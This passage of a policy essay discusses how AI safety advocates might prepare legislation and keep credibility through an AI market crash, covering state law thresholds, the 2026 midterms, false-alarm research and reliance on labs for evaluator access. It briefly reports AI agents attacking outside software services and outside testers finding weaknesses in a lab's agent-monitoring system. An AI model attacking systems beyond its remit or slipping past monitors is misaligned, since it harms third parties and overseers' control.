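This history supports parts of each view. Legislators punished a weakened industry, as Remmelt would hope, but only after a scandal, and they addressed the financial wrongdoing. Todd's forecast fits what happened to privacy law. But this is only one case, and the change of administration and the attacks of September 2001 also pushed privacy down the agenda.

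A future crash could settle more of the dispute if observers decided beforehand what to count. If Todd is right, polls should show concern about AI falling with share prices, and fewer legislators should sponsor safety bills in the following year. If concern holds up but legislators spend that year passing laws on debt and data centres, with nothing on testing or internal use of models, that would support Leicht. Remmelt's case needs stronger evidence, such as binding limits that the companies defeated in the boom but could not defeat in the crash. The outcome should also depend on what caused the crash, since a technical stall would make Todd's forecast more likely, while continued progress and a serious incident would make Remmelt's more likely.

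### What to put in a ready proposal

A proposal is ready if a legislator's staff could introduce it within days. It starts with legal text, including definitions, duties, deadlines, penalties and a start date. If advocates supply only principles, staff have to write the rest in a hurry, and lobbyists will offer to help them draft it.

The draft law must also name an enforcer and define its powers. These might include demanding documents, testing models before release, and ordering a company to stop using a model. Giving the job to an existing body is quicker than creating an agency, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked mostly through voluntary agreements with labs, so it would need new legal powers.

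Someone has to estimate what enforcement would cost and say who would pay. Suppose it takes 40 specialists at $300,000 each, plus $8 million of computing power, for a total of $20 million a year. A levy on AI companies' revenue could easily raise that in a boom. If their revenue halved, the levy would raise half as much, just when the enforcer had the most to do. The law could set a minimum payment or let the enforcer build up a reserve in good years.

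A bill needs sponsors in both parties, preferably on the committees that will handle it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September, Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were pursuing a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Josh Hawley, another Republican, was investigating AI's "existential risk". Advocates should recheck their list of potential sponsors after every election.

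Allies should also agree on the text of a proposal, not just its general aim. A trade union, an authors' group and a safety organisation may all want AI companies to pay for harm but disagree about which harms come first. They will find it easier to settle that before a crisis than during negotiations, when a company can win over one of them with a concession.

The last component is evidence from incidents, test results, and experience with similar rules in other industries. It goes out of date quickly. A file on models from 2025 would convince few people in 2027, so somebody has to update it at least twice a year.

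The proposal should have several versions, as proposals for mass transit did. Most of the text can stay the same while the opening argument and a few provisions change.

| Crisis | What angers the public | What Congress is likely to be writing | What a safety proposal could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market losses | Lost savings, hidden debt, talk of bailouts | A rescue, or rules on accounts and lending | Outside testing for any lab that takes public money; safety duties that pass to whoever buys a failed lab's models |
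| Safety incident | The harm, and any attempt to hide it | Emergency limits and investigations | Tests before release; fast incident reports; power to halt a model |
| Both together | A company that cut safety work to save money | Investigations, then a broad bill | Minimum spending on safety; protection for staff who report cuts |

A rough calculation can show whether preparing a policy package is worth the money. Suppose drafting the package costs $600,000 and keeping it current costs $150,000 a year, or $1.05 million in total over three years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a suitable crash in that time, and that having the package ready would then raise the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points. Preparation therefore adds 3 percentage points to the overall chance of a good law, at an expected cost of $35 million per additional law. If another $300,000 pays for versions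 that also suit a safety incident or a change of government, and this raises the chance of a suitable opportunity to 60%, the expected cost falls to $22.5 million. These figures are invented, but a package that depends on one kind of crisis will usually be poor value.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers how a crisis could lead governments to coordinate internationally, and recommends ways to prepare for such a crisis.

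### The crash plans that already exist

Several American groups have written policies for an AI crash, but very little of what they propose concerns safety. For example, Matthew Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, published in 2026 by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, mostly argues that AI companies would not deserve a rescue. Its policies follow three principles: the government should let failing companies go bankrupt, help workers, consumers and small businesses instead, and stop the kinds of lending and accounting that inflated the bubble.

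Scherer's paper is incomplete as a ready proposal. He says a full account of the alternatives is beyond its scope, and he provides no bill text or cost estimate and does not name an enforcer. None of the recommendations deals with dangerous models, testing, or the security of a lab's systems.

The omission makes sense given what Scherer believes. In the same publication, he describes superintelligence as an idea with no evidence behind it, and the title of *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* makes his priorities clear. Remmelt has this sort of ally in mind, a determined opponent of the AI companies who would see no reason to spend political capital on catastrophic risk.

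Even so, parts of the plan would affect safety. Scherer wants large private companies to follow the same disclosure rules as listed ones, which would expose OpenAI's finances and perhaps some of its risks. He also wants regulators to stop big technology companies from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash. This restriction could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but it could also send the most capable models to a buyer with no safety staff. A safety organisation could support it on the condition that any buyer meets a security standard.

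In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he said that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve might postpone the worst for a few months, or perhaps a year or two, but that the sums were too large for them to manage without Congress. If he is right, both parties will feel they must pass a bill, and it could include safety conditions. But opponents of bailouts may reject any bill that helps AI companies, whatever the conditions. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, warns politicians that anything short of complete opposition will anger voters.

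Ramzanali's plan is more developed. It has eight parts, often refers to bills already introduced in Congress, and would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud computing service. His proposed regulator would cover privacy, competition and transparency. His proposal most relevant to safety is a set of rules for cloud companies, including a duty to know who their customers are, which could help catch someone training a dangerous model in secret. He says that other AI crises, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, deserve their own plans.

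He may also have found sponsors. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, where he works, held an event on the coming AI crisis, and the event's title named Senators Warren and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Warren's involvement links the plan directly to the last successful example of this approach.

New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would automatically turn a failed company that was vital to the economy into a public utility, with industry levies paying the cost. Because the change would be automatic, it would not depend on Congress acting during a panic. Safety advocates could propose a similar law requiring a bankrupt lab to place its models under a court-appointed guardian until a qualified buyer appeared.

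### How a law written in a boom can fail in a crash

The strongest AI safety laws in America are state laws designed to apply to rich companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, among other duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and shows how the gap would work. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and only they can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents,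 but the law sets no fine for failing to.

Suppose a lab earns $1.5 billion in 2027 and $450 million in 2028. It counts as large throughout 2028, because the test uses the previous year's figure. It stops counting as large on 1 January 2029, even though its models are as capable as they were the day before.

The biggest labs are very unlikely to fall below the threshold this way. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, would have to lose 99% of it. The gap matters more for smaller labs and for new labs that raise billions from investors before they sell anything. These new labs can fall outside the main duties even in a boom.

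A sale could create a bigger gap. If another company buys a whole lab, the lab remains a developer, and the buyer's revenue counts because the buyer is an affiliate. But bankruptcy courts often sell assets separately. A buyer that acquires only the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has not trained the model, so it might fall outside California's definition however much revenue it has. Retraining the model might bring the buyer within the definition, but a court would have to decide how much retraining counts.

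Illinois's SB 315 needs the same check. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If Illinois measures size by the previous year's revenue, as California does, a lab whose revenue fell below the threshold in 2027 would be exempt before its first audit.

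The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Because this test counted past spending, a company that met it would still meet it after a crash. Anyone who bought full rights to such a model also took on the seller's duties. The state later adopted a revenue test in negotiations with the governor. A legislature that prefers to keep a revenue test could use a company's highest revenue in the past three or five years, so that a drop in revenue wouldn't immediately end coverage.

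The sale itself needs a federal rule, because bankruptcy is federal law. Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000 during the last technology crash, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress restricted such sales in 2005, and courts now appoint an ombudsman to advise on some of them. A similar rule could block the sale of a frontier model until the buyer had shown that it could keep the weights secure. But Congress took five years to act after Toysmart, and a stolen model could do damage much sooner than that.

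### The window of late 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 created an opportunity for new policy without a financial crash. Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The AI industry's political groups did badly. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the main one lost the only competitive race it had entered in South Carolina, while groups supporting AI safety won many of their races. The companies thus lost political influence before they had lost much money, although shares fell sharply two days later.

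Hashim doubts that AI decided many races outside local contests. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarising a column by Casey Newton, lists prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as voters' main concerns. Where AI mattered, the issue was usually data centres. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on them, and the new governor of Texas had campaigned for an immediate moratorium. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

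Such bans could slow the growth of computing power, but they do not require anyone to test a model, and Newton points out that labs can build elsewhere. In Kingdon's terms, the political stream has shifted considerably, but much of the public is worried about a different problem from the one safety proposals address.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027, with safety standards, mandatory testing, and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks it would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Two months before Hashim's prediction, Basu thought federal agreement on AI was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whoever won Congress.

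Whether a bill becomes law depends heavily on the president. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Revell (2026) also stresses that President Trump keeps his veto in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

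Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the defeat may cost some of his advisers their influence and the companies are softening their opposition. In September, Trump dismissed calls for limits as a "conspiracy", but two weeks later he agreed voluntary commitments with the labs. This shows he can change his position, but the commitments also give him a reason to call a law unnecessary. A narrow law on testing and reporting, like the Thune–Klobuchar plan, therefore looks much more likely than one requiring approval of new models. Basu himself conceded that narrow bipartisan measures might pass.

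Congress's record with technology is another reason for caution. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Congress acted quickly in the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic but has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but little followed. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Newton similarly compares AI with social media, where years of debate after 2016 produced no meaningful federal law and left the matter mostly to judges and juries.

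The new majority can gather evidence even without passing a new law. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more oversight because committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Labs' documents about their internal tests could help a later bill more than another year of outside argument would.

Congress looks less likely to override state AI laws than it did in June. That month, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden those laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks the election has disrupted Republican plans to override state laws. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of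 state rules to survive, though they see a chance of a federal standard.

Someone with a finished bill should therefore try to pass it in early 2027 rather than save it for a crash. The new Congress meets in January, and by 2028 the presidential campaign will take up much of its attention. If the bill fails, its supporters will still have the text, the sponsors and a record of who objected to what.

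### Ways a prepared proposal can fail

In a crash, the most likely failure is a law that leaves out AI safety. Congress could respond to investors' losses with strict rules on debt and accounting, then conclude that it had dealt with AI. The chance to pass safety measures would then be lost, just as if Congress had voted them down. Advocates can reduce this risk by offering one or two short safety provisions that fit into a financial bill, such as a duty to disclose serious incidents to investors as well as regulators.

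A rushed law may not last. In 1988 Congress voted by wide margins for a large expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress repealed most of the expansion 17 months later because many of the people paying a new surtax did not think the benefits were worth it. An AI law could also be repealed if it imposed visible costs on thousands of small software companies in its first year and its main benefit was preventing a disaster that people never saw. Legislators could limit the early duties to a few large developers and add others gradually.

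Legislators can also weaken a law by raising the threshold at which it applies. The Dodd–Frank Act required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser supervision in its review. Thresholds for AI developers would be just as easy to raise, particularly if a struggling lab said that compliance costs were about to put it out of business.

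A federal law can leave people with less protection than they had. If Congress passes a weak national standard that overrides state laws, California's incident reports and Illinois's audits could disappear. Advocates should decide in advance which state requirements they would give up, and for what. A national law that sets a minimum and lets states go further avoids this problem, but AI companies will press hardest on this point because they have the most to gain from a single set of rules.

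Finally, a group can hold back its proposal too long while waiting for the ideal crisis. Ramzanali, whose whole plan is about a crash, thinks Congress would do better to pass the plan before one happens.

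## Keeping credibility if AI is declared a bubble

A finished bill is of little use if legislators no longer trust the people who wrote it. Leicht thinks AI policy experts could lose that trust after a fall in AI shares, even if models keep improving.

### How a market fall comes to look like a refutation

Leicht argues that these experts earned their reputations by telling officials, mostly correctly, that AI would advance faster than most people expected. They still think officials underestimate what is coming, so they tend to keep quiet about reasons for doubt. They also present test results, investment figures and government support in the most impressive light.

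Officials keep memos and meeting notes, so after a crash, anyone who wants to dismiss the experts can compare those documents with share prices. An expert could accurately reply that the forecast was about the technology, not the market, but that will sound like an excuse if the memo used rising investment as evidence. Better models may eventually prove the expert right, but Leicht expects the backlash to come first. He thinks the AI companies have the most to lose because they made the boldest predictions most publicly.

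How much trust an adviser loses in a crash should depend on what they said beforehand. Suppose an official is 70% confident that an adviser understands where AI is heading, and puts the chance of a crash at 60% if the adviser is wrong. If the adviser had said that shares could easily crash while models improved, the official might put the chance of a crash at 30% if the adviser is right. A crash would then shift the odds that the adviser is right from 7:3 to 7:6, lowering the official's confidence to 54%. If the adviser had instead pointed to rising investment as proof, the official might put the chance of a crash at only 5% if the adviser is right. A crash would then shift the odds to 7:36, lowering the official's confidence to 16%.

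Leicht was writing in 2025, when officials were asking whether GPT-5 was a flop. By late 2026 they had evidence beyond forecasts, including attacks by OpenAI's agents on two outside software services. A crash should therefore do less damage than he feared to the credibility of people who warn about such incidents.

### Speaking early, staying silent or thinking again

Todd advises saying publicly, before a crash, that one is possible. In the example above, a statement like this makes the difference between 16% and 54%. He also became more wary of hyping what AI will do in the short term, because hype makes the case for safety seem to depend on short-term progress.

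But a cautious statement gives opponents something to quote while the boom lasts, and some officials will take it as a reason to wait. An advocate who plays down short-term progress may also be wrong, as anyone who did so at the start of 2026 would have been.

Leicht thinks it is already too late for this kind of hedging. Some forecasters had explained that they now expected everything a little later, or that they had only predicted "transformative" AI and not superintelligence. He says the public never noticed these distinctions, and that drawing them during an argument about bubbles just lets sceptics claim that the believers are retreating.

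Leicht's objection is stronger against public statements than private ones. Opponents can't easily quote a sentence about market risk from a confidential briefing, and Leicht himself says officials will look up their old briefings after a crash.

After a crash, Leicht's advice is to "do nothing". People whose standing rested on bold claims about investment and progress should stay out of public view until interest revives. Explaining in public that they never ruled out a bubble will only remind everyone of their earlier claims.

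Silence does the most harm if a dangerous model appears during the slump. Suppose that in that case a timely response would be 20 percentage points more likely if advocates had stayed in touch with officials than if they had vanished and needed to reintroduce themselves. Suppose also that if the model appears only after the slump, the credibility preserved by silence would make a timely response 5 points more likely. Silence is then worthwhile if the probability of a dangerous model during the slump is below 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. The probability might well be that low in a technical stall, but it could easily be higher in a crash with continued progress, which is the kind Leicht expects, so his advice fits his own forecast rather badly.

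A group could instead stop commenting on markets and on when advanced AI will arrive, but keep publishing test results and incident reports. This would fit Leicht's own complaint that AI policy pays too much attention to products. If the group published them every quarter, it would still be in contact with officials when they needed the evidence.

Bouchard goes further and wants effective altruists to re-examine their reasons for believing that AGI is close, ideally before any crash. Bouchard fears they might instead reinterpret a failed forecast as a success, for example by saying that safety measures held AI back, or keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done for about seven years with self-driving Teslas.

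Re-examination takes time, and opponents may treat it as a confession. It can also go wrong if it is prompted by share prices, which are weak evidence about the technology. Parts of Bouchard's own view look weaker now. In December 2025 he wrote that generative AI could do little of financial value for businesses, shortly before the leading labs' revenue began growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Bouchard had also cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. One reader replied that "unlikely" could still mean a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify AI safety work.

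That reply can defend the case for AI safety after a crash, but only for people who had argued from a 10% chance all along. An organisation that spent the boom telling officials AGI was nearly certain by 2028 can't use it without explaining why its estimate changed.

### What false alarms do to trust

The "cry wolf effect" is psychologists' name for the tendency to ignore warnings after earlier false alarms. Much of the useful evidence comes from weather forecasting. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. On each of 60 nights, salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads untreated cost $5,000 if they froze. Most of the students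 received advice from a computer program, which recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student's group. At these costs, 20% is the best threshold.

The table covers the students who received advice. The trust scale runs from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1 means students followed the advice no more often than they would have without seeing it. The missed freezes follow from LeClerc's published counts.

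| Program recommends salt at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the program a little more when it gave fewer false alarms. But at the 40% threshold, where it missed most freezes, they stopped following its advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference among students who saw only the advice.

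Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, nearly halfway to the best possible result of $920. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could have been due to chance.

LeClerc also found that stating a low probability can make people take too few precautions, which matters for warnings about catastrophe. In his earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was around 20% and salting was still the right choice, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. People tend to take a low number to mean "it won't happen". He suggested also stating how far a risk has risen above its usual level, although this can make people too cautious.

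In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) used a simpler game, with 240 students in the main study. In each of 100 rounds, a player paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Flat recommendations were better at keeping players to their usual choice, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Players were also more likely to discount a flat recommendation after false alarms. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Someone who asks a government to do something unusual about AI should therefore probably give a probability along with the advice.

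Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored the warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. The false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted whether they took shelter, but it didn't predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. Respondents also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is. Several earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had found no effect from false alarms.

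That last finding may be the most relevant to AI. Many people might take a fall in share prices as a sign that warnings about dangerous models were false alarms, even though none of those warnings were about share prices.

The weather is a poor guide in other ways. The students learned every night whether the road had frozen, while a forecast of powerful AI may take years to test. They also had only a few dollars at stake, and nobody was trying to turn them against the forecaster. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the size of these effects about how far trust in AI safety groups would fall. The advantage of stating a probability is more likely to apply to AI, because it appeared in two different games. The students also stopped following a program that missed most freezes, even though they trusted it no less. This is a reason for AI safety groups not to stay silent, since people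 may ignore the advice of someone who often fails to warn them.

### Forecasts that changed

When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the midpoint of his own forecast at 2028. By Bouchard's account, the date had moved to 2029 by that December. During the same year, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their estimate for AGI from 2030 to 2033.

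Sceptics made use of this, but an experiment on snow forecasts suggests that revising a date does less harm than sticking to a wrong one. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, had 363 students advise schools on whether to close, using forecasts made two days and one day ahead. The students rated their trust in the forecasts after learning how much snow had fallen.

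Average trust on a six-point scale was 3.07 when the second forecast differed from the first and 3.21 when the two agreed. It was 2.93 when the final forecast turned out wrong and 3.35 when it was right. Relative to the spread of the ratings, a wrong forecast lowered trust about three times as much as a changed one. In a later, similar experiment, changing the forecast raised trust, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty.

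Revising forecasts can still become a way of never being wrong. Predictable revisions are a warning sign. Someone who expects to lower their estimate next year should lower it now, so an honest forecaster's dates should sometimes move earlier as well as later. METR's evidence of faster progress in 2026 was a reason to move them earlier. Publishing the whole forecast, such as 20% by 2027 and 50% by 2030, also helps, because people remember a single year in a title long after the authors have changed their view.

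Vague wording causes a different problem. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. When the time was up, he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, and later that it was true of many teams but not all. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, so Bouchard could call the prediction a failure while Amodei called it a success.

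In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hedged by saying that investors were overexcited about AI but that he still thought the technology extremely important. Leicht thought Altman wanted quotations he could point to after a sell-off, and that policymakers saw through this. Listeners have good reason to doubt a chief executive who warns of a bubble while raising money on the strength of the boom, but they could believe the same remark from an adviser with no shares to sell.

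### The charge that warnings are marketing

A crash would also strengthen the accusation that warnings about AI were always a sales technique. The accusation spread in September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, supported him and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety concerns, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

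In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (*The American Prospect*), Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that money might be the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic planned to coordinate a slowdown. Both companies were spending investors' cash very quickly, and slowing down together would let each save money without falling behind. Wimbish and Dayen saw the beginnings of a cartel in these plans and preferred to apply existing laws.

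Other critics think warnings bring in money. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk about extinction are really saying their work is important enough to deserve enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) and Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) make similar arguments. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) objects that such talk draws attention away from data centres and military uses of AI.

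Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a further accusation, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made in *The New York Times* in December. At the end of November, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. On the Monday morning, Amodei called for more regulation and Anthropic's shares jumped. Anthropic did not address the rumour until its paper came out that evening. The paper concerned a possible weakness in a future encryption method, and exploiting that weakness would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

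Tufekci accepts that she cannot prove the companies plan these panics, but she objects that they profit from them and that the rules they propose would mainly hurt their competitors. If the leading labs were worried, she argues, they could slow down by themselves. Anthropic paused for six weeks but wanted the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

Each of these accusations needs different evidence. If a lab issues warnings to attract investors, it should issue more of them when it is short of cash. If it uses warnings to excuse a slowdown forced by lack of money, they should coincide with spending cuts. If it issues them to burden rivals, it should favour rules that only large companies can meet. A single rise in Anthropic's share price cannot show whether any of these accusations is true.

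Defenders of the warnings can reply that a claim may be true even if the people making it profit from it. For example, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked another, Hugging Face. The rumour about RSA was wrong, but within days it became clear that there was a real problem with encryption. The National Security Agency issued its own warning on 2 December, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in some encryption now in use.

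Many of the people warning about AI also have no company to promote. The researcher Nate Soares argued that the threat is real in an essay published alongside Marx's. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reached the same conclusion from recent reports and called for aggressive regulation.

Pointing to what the labs have given up is a weaker reply, because self-interest could also explain those actions. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public could show sincere concern, but a company that feared a poor reception from investors might have done the same.

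Safety organisations can avoid much of the charge by relying on evidence that the labs did not supply, and by supporting measures their critics also want. Tufekci's own list includes standards, liability, audits and access for independent researchers, much of which safety groups already propose. (Groups with close financial ties to a lab will find this harder.)

### Rewriting claims to survive a crash

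One way to check a claim is to ask whether it would still hold if AI shares halved overnight. The claims on the left of the table would not. Those on the right rest on tests or incidents, and each has a probability and a date. The probabilities are illustrative, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

| Claim resting on money | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "Cloud companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, so transformative AI is nearly here." | "AI models have been completing longer and longer software tasks. There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028 an outside tester will report a model that completes month-long tasks half the time." |
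| "The labs' revenue is multiplying every year, so AI agents will soon be out of control." | "OpenAI's agents have attacked two outside software services. There is an 80% chance that during 2027 a victim or a government will confirm another attack by a frontier lab's agents." |
| "Investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so even the market believes AI could be catastrophic." | "Anthropic says it halted several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons. There is a 50% chance that by 31 December 2027 a government or court will confirm an attempt to use AI for this purpose." |

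The 60% estimate starts from a published trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2029 if the pace of 2019 to 2025 continues, and METR's more recent evidence is a reason to expect that somewhat sooner. The claim should also specify that it will lapse rather than count as a success if nobody has a test long enough to check it.

If attacks like those on RubyGems and Hugging Face happen independently at an average rate of two a year, the chance of at least one in 2027 is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Labs have probably tightened their controls since those attacks, which justifies lowering the figure slightly, to 80%. The organisation should also say that two incidents are very little data.

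The biological claim has the weakest support because it starts from a company's account of its own vigilance, the sort of statement critics call marketing. Naming Anthropic as the source and asking for outside confirmation makes the claim more modest and much easier to defend.

An organisation that makes ten independent claims with 80% confidence in each should expect about two to be wrong. If it says this when it publishes the claims, and reports all ten results, a wrong claim will look less like a broken promise.

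### What to withdraw if progress stalls

In a purely financial crash, an organisation would need to withdraw only the claims in the left-hand column and anything else that used investment or revenue as proof. In a technical stall, it would need to withdraw more, starting with the claim about month-long tasks. Suppose that claim initially has a 60% chance of coming true, and that the chance of nine months passing without a clearly better model is 10% if the claim will come true and 40% if it won't. After such a gap, the claim's probability would fall to 27%, and the organisation should stop using it as a reason to hurry.

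It should also withdraw predictions that AI will automate AI research by a particular early date, and arguments that Congress has no time for ordinary hearings. It can keep the claim that AI could eventually become dangerous, with later dates and a lower probability for the next few years.

Claims about incidents should mostly stay credible, because existing models would remain in use. An agent that can break into a software service could still do so if later models fell short of expectations. People might even find more ways to misuse a model that stays on the market for years.

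When the organisation withdraws a claim, it should send the withdrawal to the officials who received the original, quoting the old wording and explaining what changed. Officials who later find the old memo will then find the correction with it.

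## Building relationships beyond the AI companies

Safety groups are more convincing when their evidence comes from outside the AI companies, but some of the most important evidence exists only inside them. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. Outsiders need a company's permission to study such models, and a company that runs short of money may stop giving it.

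### What the labs provide

Safety advocates get four main things from the labs, and each costs the lab something.

| | What it costs the lab | What a crash could do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and data | Staff time, free computing, the risk of leaks | The employees who help evaluators lose their jobs, or a new owner ends the arrangement |
| Jobs in safety research | Salaries and computing power | Managers cut work that brings in no revenue |
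| Voluntary commitments | Slower releases | Managers drop whatever delays a sale |
| Political support | Donations and the goodwill of other companies | The lab lobbies only for its own survival |

METR, for example, has received access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. (Tokens are the units of text that models process and customers pay for.) METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, but neither owns a frontier model.

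Political support can be just as valuable. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A lab raising tens of billions can easily afford that, but it would struggle to defend the gift during layoffs.

Anthropic's stock market listing may make access harder to get. Test results for an unreleased model can now move the share price, so the company has another reason to limit who sees them. Evaluators who see the results cannot legally trade on them or tip off anyone who might.

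### What access reveals and what it leaves out

The best argument for staying close to the labs is that the dangers are likely to appear there first. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, points out that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing. Outsiders who find a problem at that stage may be able to get it fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, though METR has not checked.

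METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found models improving about twice as fast as before, shows how much a lab can reveal to outside evaluators. The evaluators spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, which nobody could have learned from the public report.

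However, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster, which would be bad for safety and for its own business. Readers have to trust METR for much of the conclusion, although METR kept the right to tell them where redactions mattered.

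Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it splits its computing power between improving models and making them safer. In a crash, that split is one of the first figures an outsider would want, because a lab can cut its safety team's computing power without laying anyone off.

METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs to be independent. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

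Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But evaluators can still depend on the company in other ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and a workspace.

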